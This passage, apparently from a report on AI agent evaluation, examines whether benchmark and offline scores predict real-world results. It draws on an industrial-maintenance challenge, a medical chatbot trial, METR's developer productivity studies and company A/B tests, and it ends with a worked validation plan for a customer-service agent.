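Scores also predict results less well when the agents are closely matched. If the evaluator compares only agents from the middle of the range, and their scores vary half as much, the same relationship gives a correlation of about 0.3 instead of 0.54. Companies are usually choosing between the leading models, which are often closely matched.

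### Public and hidden scores for industrial agents

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues argue in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (June 2026) that leaderboards should take account of how well a ranking carries over to tasks outside the leaderboard. Their paper is about agents that help maintain industrial equipment, such as the chillers that cool large buildings. Their most direct evidence comes from a 2025 competition, which Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) describe in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge*.

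Teams in the planning track improved how an agent divides a request into steps, while the organisers kept the rest of the agent fixed. Teams in the execution track improved how it carries out those steps. All entries used the same language model, Llama 3 70B. Teams could see their scores on 11 public scenarios, and the organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar types of equipment.

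| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 20 | 13 |
| Different public scores among them | 8 | 5 |
| Average public score | 54% | 55% |
| Average hidden score | 43% | 53% |
| Correlation of public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, the public leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two other teams rose from 45% to 64%. Their ranks changed a lot, but their scores changed by only two or three scenarios out of 11.

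The competition's organisers conclude that public execution scores don't predict hidden performance, but thirteen entries are too few to establish that. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public scores may have been misleading, useless or moderately helpful. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. The entries were also closely matched because they shared a model, and many had tied scores.

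The planning result is better evidence that public ranks predicted hidden ones, but the average score still fell by 11 points. Some of that drop likely came from the organisers keeping each team's best public entry, which favours lucky runs. The hidden scenarios may also have been harder.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes three tests of whether a ranking transfers:

- *Held-out scenarios.* The evaluator splits a benchmark at random, keeping the same mix of tasks in both parts, and compares the rankings. A benchmark that fails this mild test is in serious trouble, but passing it proves little.
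- *Transfer between subsets.* The evaluator ranks agents on five kinds of equipment and checks the ranking on a sixth, for example hydraulic pumps.
- *Altered requests.* The evaluator rewords each request, renames the equipment, expresses the dates differently or adds irrelevant details, without changing the correct answer.

Patel and colleagues would consider their argument refuted if, for example, the rank correlation reached 0.85 in at least two of these tests, which they haven't yet run. They cite a related experiment in which rewriting requests in the vague style of equipment operators cut the pass rate from 80.6% to 48.6%, but that drop alone doesn't show whether the ranking would change.

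None of these tests involves deployment. Hidden scenarios usually share the public scenarios' simulated equipment, prepared requests and grader, so they miss the same problems. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on outcomes such as false alarms, equipment incidents or how often operators overrule the agent.

### A medical trial with members of the public

The outcome can depend on the user as much as on the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

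Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group. Participants in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios.

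Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts show that a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so some information was lost before participants had to decide anything. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important details. The models also mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant, and participants were little better than chance at picking out the right ones. When two people described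 almost the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, the model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions and, for each model and scenario, compared the model's exam score with participants' results. The two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of the participants using it succeeded.

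They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which did better than the real participants. When the simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real participants scored only about two or three points higher at choosing a course of action, and no higher at naming conditions. The margins of error are wide, but the result suggests that benchmarks with simulated customers, such as τ-bench, may not predict how well agents do with real ones.

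The study's participants weren't ill, and it measured their decisions rather than their health. It ran from August to October 2024, and newer models may ask patients better questions, but higher exam scores wouldn't show that they do. The study also tested only three models, too few to show whether an exam would rank models correctly for use by patients.

### METR's developer trials

METR ran a similar test in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers completed 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one.

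Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%. The best models of that period passed 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, according to METR, so an employer could easily have inferred from the scores that AI would save these developers time. The developers' mistaken estimates also show why a survey of users is a poor measure of speed.

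These results are now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR started a follow-up study of newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the estimates in February.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

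Both of the newer intervals include zero effect, but METR believes the true saving was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. The experiment therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helped most.

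Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long a single task had taken. METR is considering shorter experiments with better pay, a fixed set of required tasks, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI throughout. This last change would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, but those who like AI most would be even more likely to refuse to take part.

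### Offline scores and live results at three companies

Companies can compare scores with outcomes more directly because they have a steady supply of customers. An offline score is one the company gets before customers use the agent.

Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, describe an agent at T-Tech that answers questions about a referral programme. They tested candidate agents on 500 conversations that staff had handled, then randomly assigned 19,118 customers to four candidates and the existing bot for nine days. One candidate used GPT-5.5, another was trained to imitate GPT-5.5, and two were trained with reinforcement learning. One of those two was also rewarded for answers that resembled templates of staff replies.

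| Candidate | Answers with unsupported claims or broken rules (offline) | Addressed the customer's need (offline) | Closed without staff (live) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% to 18% | 83% to 86% | 85.2% |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 82.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with templates | 23.5% | 72.4% | 78.6% |
| Final reinforcement learning version | 8.6% | 71.5% | 84.4% |

The two offline measures rank the candidates very differently, but both have a rank correlation of 0.4 with the live result (the squared differences in rank add up to 6 in each case, so ρ = 1 − 36/60). A random ranking of four candidates would correlate at least this well 9 times in 24. The trial is large enough to compare the candidates, but four candidates are far too few to show which offline measure better predicts live results.

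The trial showed that one measure was misleading. An automated judge compared answers by how well they matched the staff templates, and it preferred the template-trained candidate to the final version in 74% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But with real customers, the template-trained candidate closed fewer conversations than the final version and reduced staff time per customer by 11%, compared with 29% for the final version.

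Stoianov and colleagues then tested the final version of the new agent against the existing bot for eight days, with about 17,500 conversations each. The new agent closed 80.8% of its conversations without staff, compared with 63.3% for the old bot. A conversation also closes when the customer gives up, so they checked how many customers made contact again within 48 hours. The rate was 28.9% for the new agent and 34.1% for the old bot. Experts also found mistakes in 9.3% of the new agent's conversations that they reviewed, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. These results are good evidence of better service, though the 48-hour check misses customers who discover a problem later, such as a bonus that never arrived.

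In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) found closer agreement between offline scores and customer satisfaction at the bank Nubank. Automated judges counted failures by an agent that helps customers whose bank cards haven't arrived. The bank launched ten variants of the agent, each to 1% of traffic at first. The two that improved most offline had 20 to 25 points fewer failures than the original agent, and they gained 37 points on a satisfaction scale based on how likely customers are to recommend the service. A variant with almost no offline improvement had almost no gain in satisfaction.

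But many of the variants built on earlier ones, so they aren't independent evidence. The team also used the judges to drop unpromising variants before launch, so it couldn't learn whether customers would have liked any of them.

Nubank's other agents show that larger offline gains don't always bring larger gains in satisfaction. Its debt agent's failures fell by only 3.5 points, but satisfaction rose by 40 points. Its credit-limit agent cut two kinds of failure by 11 and 15 points, and satisfaction rose by 4.5. Gupta and colleagues warn that a company can also raise satisfaction by passing hard cases to staff, so they report the share of cases that customers settle without staff too.

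The largest study, Meta's *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026), examined 489 comparisons between versions of an assistant, drawn from 27 live experiments. Its raw offline score estimates how likely users are to return within six hours. A second prediction combines this score with other information, such as whether the new model belongs to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. The live outcome was user engagement over seven days. The researchers computed each prediction before the corresponding experiment.

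The main test covers the last eight experiments, with 113 comparisons.

| Prediction | Clear predictions | Correct | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, all comparisons | 72 | 24 | 31 |
| Combined prediction, all comparisons | 75 | 58 | 0 |
| Raw score, models in the same tier | 40 | 23 | 0 |
| Combined prediction, models in the same tier | 42 | 25 | 0 |

The remaining predictions concerned differences that the live experiments couldn't confirm. Every prediction in the wrong direction came from comparing models in different tiers, and most of the correction came from the information about tiers. Within a tier, the combined prediction was right in only two more cases than the raw score. Comparisons within a tier are harder to predict but more useful, because the team mainly wants to choose between training checkpoints and between sets of instructions for the same model.

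Li and colleagues chose their analysis after seeing the outcomes, which left them some room to pick one that made their results look better. They also stress that engagement isn't the same as benefit to the user. Someone may return within six hours because the first answer was wrong, so even a score that predicts engagement perfectly could lead the company to choose a worse assistant.

*A/B Agent* (2026) compares pieces of work instead of agents. A language model scored proposed changes to a product, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the changes' results in live tests. The correlation was slightly higher, at 0.74, for its correctness scores alone.

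### Which field method to use

Companies can learn a good deal about a new agent before it serves customers. They can replay past cases, or run the agent in shadow mode, where it receives live requests but staff handle them, and its replies are not sent and its actions are not carried out.

| Method | What it can establish | Cost | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed production cases | Whether the agent can handle requests the company has already received | Low, and easy to repeat | Recorded customers can't respond to the new agent, and past staff answers may be wrong |
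| Shadow running | Whether the agent copes with current requests and systems, and where it disagrees with staff | Moderate, mostly for reviewing disagreements | Conversations follow the staff's replies, and nobody acts on the agent's |
| A/B test | The agent's effect on outcomes that the company records | Moderate to high, including the harm from mistakes | Short time windows, convenient outcomes, and effects of one group on the other |
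| Randomised trial with recruited people | The effect on people's work or decisions, including things that company records miss | High, for recruitment, pay and expert scoring | Unusual volunteers, artificial tasks and people who drop out |
| Long-term follow-up | Delayed benefits and harms | High, mainly in months of waiting | Lost contact, and changes to the agent or business in the meantime |

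Replay is weakest for conversations. If a new agent asks for an order number where the old one apologised, the recording doesn't contain the customer's answer. Shadow running has the same problem after the first reply. A simulated customer can respond, but Bean and colleagues' results show that simulated users can differ greatly from real ones.

*CARE (2026)* describes a customer-service agent for food delivery. Each new version first takes a fixed simulation test, then the company inspects the transcripts, and only after that does it compare the version with the current one on live customers. The developers decided against training on satisfaction ratings because most customers never leave one, and those who do may be rating a late courier or cold food. Random assignment largely removes the effect of late couriers from the live comparison, since both groups have equally late couriers on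 average, but missing ratings can still bias the result if one agent's unhappy customers are less likely to answer.

A staged rollout gives a new agent to a small share of customers first, which limits the damage if the agent is bad. It gives a fair comparison only if the company chooses those customers at random and compares them with other customers over the same days. Even then, the groups can affect each other. If the new agent passes fewer cases to staff, queues get shorter for everyone, so the old agent's customers benefit too and the test understates the improvement.

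Long-term follow-up also needs a comparison group. If payment disputes fall in the six months after a shop launches an agent, the agent may have caused the drop, or the shop may have stopped selling an unreliable product.

### A validation plan for a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop chooses its customer-service agent by its pass rate on a benchmark of 600 tasks. As in τ-bench, each task is scored by comparing the database at the end of the task with the correct one. Two new versions of the agent score 80% and 70%. The shop would consider the benchmark worth using if an agent that scored ten points higher resolved at least two percentage points more of its customers' cases. It could test this as follows.

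1. *Fix the scores.* The shop records both scores, the exact tasks and grader, and the rest of this plan before any customer meets either version. If an automated judge does some of the grading, the shop first corrects its scores with expert labels.

2. *Screen for danger.* Staff replay 1,000 past cases and run both versions in shadow mode for a week. They exclude a version that repeatedly tries to make forbidden refunds. The shop then needs another version with a similar score, and it records the exclusion, because a benchmark that gave a dangerous agent 80% has already failed in one respect.

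3. *Assign the comparison groups.* Over the same four weeks, the shop randomly assigns 10,000 customers to each new version and 10,000 to the current agent, starting with a small share of traffic. It assigns customers and not conversations, so that anyone who returns meets the same agent. All of them stay in the analysis, including those whom the agent transfers to staff.

4. *Measure the outcome.* A customer's first case counts as resolved if the agent closes it without staff, the customer doesn't contact the shop about the same matter within 14 days, and nobody has to reverse what the agent did. Transfers count as unresolved, so an agent can't improve its result by passing on the hard cases. Some customers will have given up without complaining, so staff also call a random 300 per group whose cases look resolved.

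5. *Look for serious errors.* Experts review 1,000 random conversations from each group without knowing which agent handled them. The shop also counts payment disputes over the following 90 days, because a customer may not notice a missing refund until the next bank statement.

If the agents resolve about 60% of cases, the standard error of the difference between the two new versions is √(2 × 0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate. The shop decides in advance how it will interpret the result.

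| Higher scorer minus lower scorer | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 points | 2.6 to 5.4 | Keep using the benchmark to choose versions |
| 1.5 points | 0.1 to 2.9 | Undecided, so test more customers |
| 0.3 points | −1.1 to 1.7 | Stop using the benchmark to choose versions |

An interval entirely below two points would discredit the benchmark for this purpose. If the two versions were equally good, the trial would have about an 82% chance of producing such an interval. If the higher-scoring version made clearly more serious errors, even if it resolved more cases, that would discredit the benchmark as evidence that a version is safe to release.

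Comparing the new versions with the current agent's group also shows whether either one is an improvement. If both do worse than the current agent, the shop shouldn't release either, however well the benchmark ranked them.

The benchmark could pick the better of two versions by luck, so the shop repeats the comparison with later releases. It keeps the current agent on a small share of traffic as a fixed reference and records how much better or worse each new version does over the same weeks. After 20 versions, it can calculate the correlation between benchmark scores and these differences, but a correlation of 0.54 would still have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.79. If the developers start training agents on the benchmark's tasks, the shop has to start the record over.
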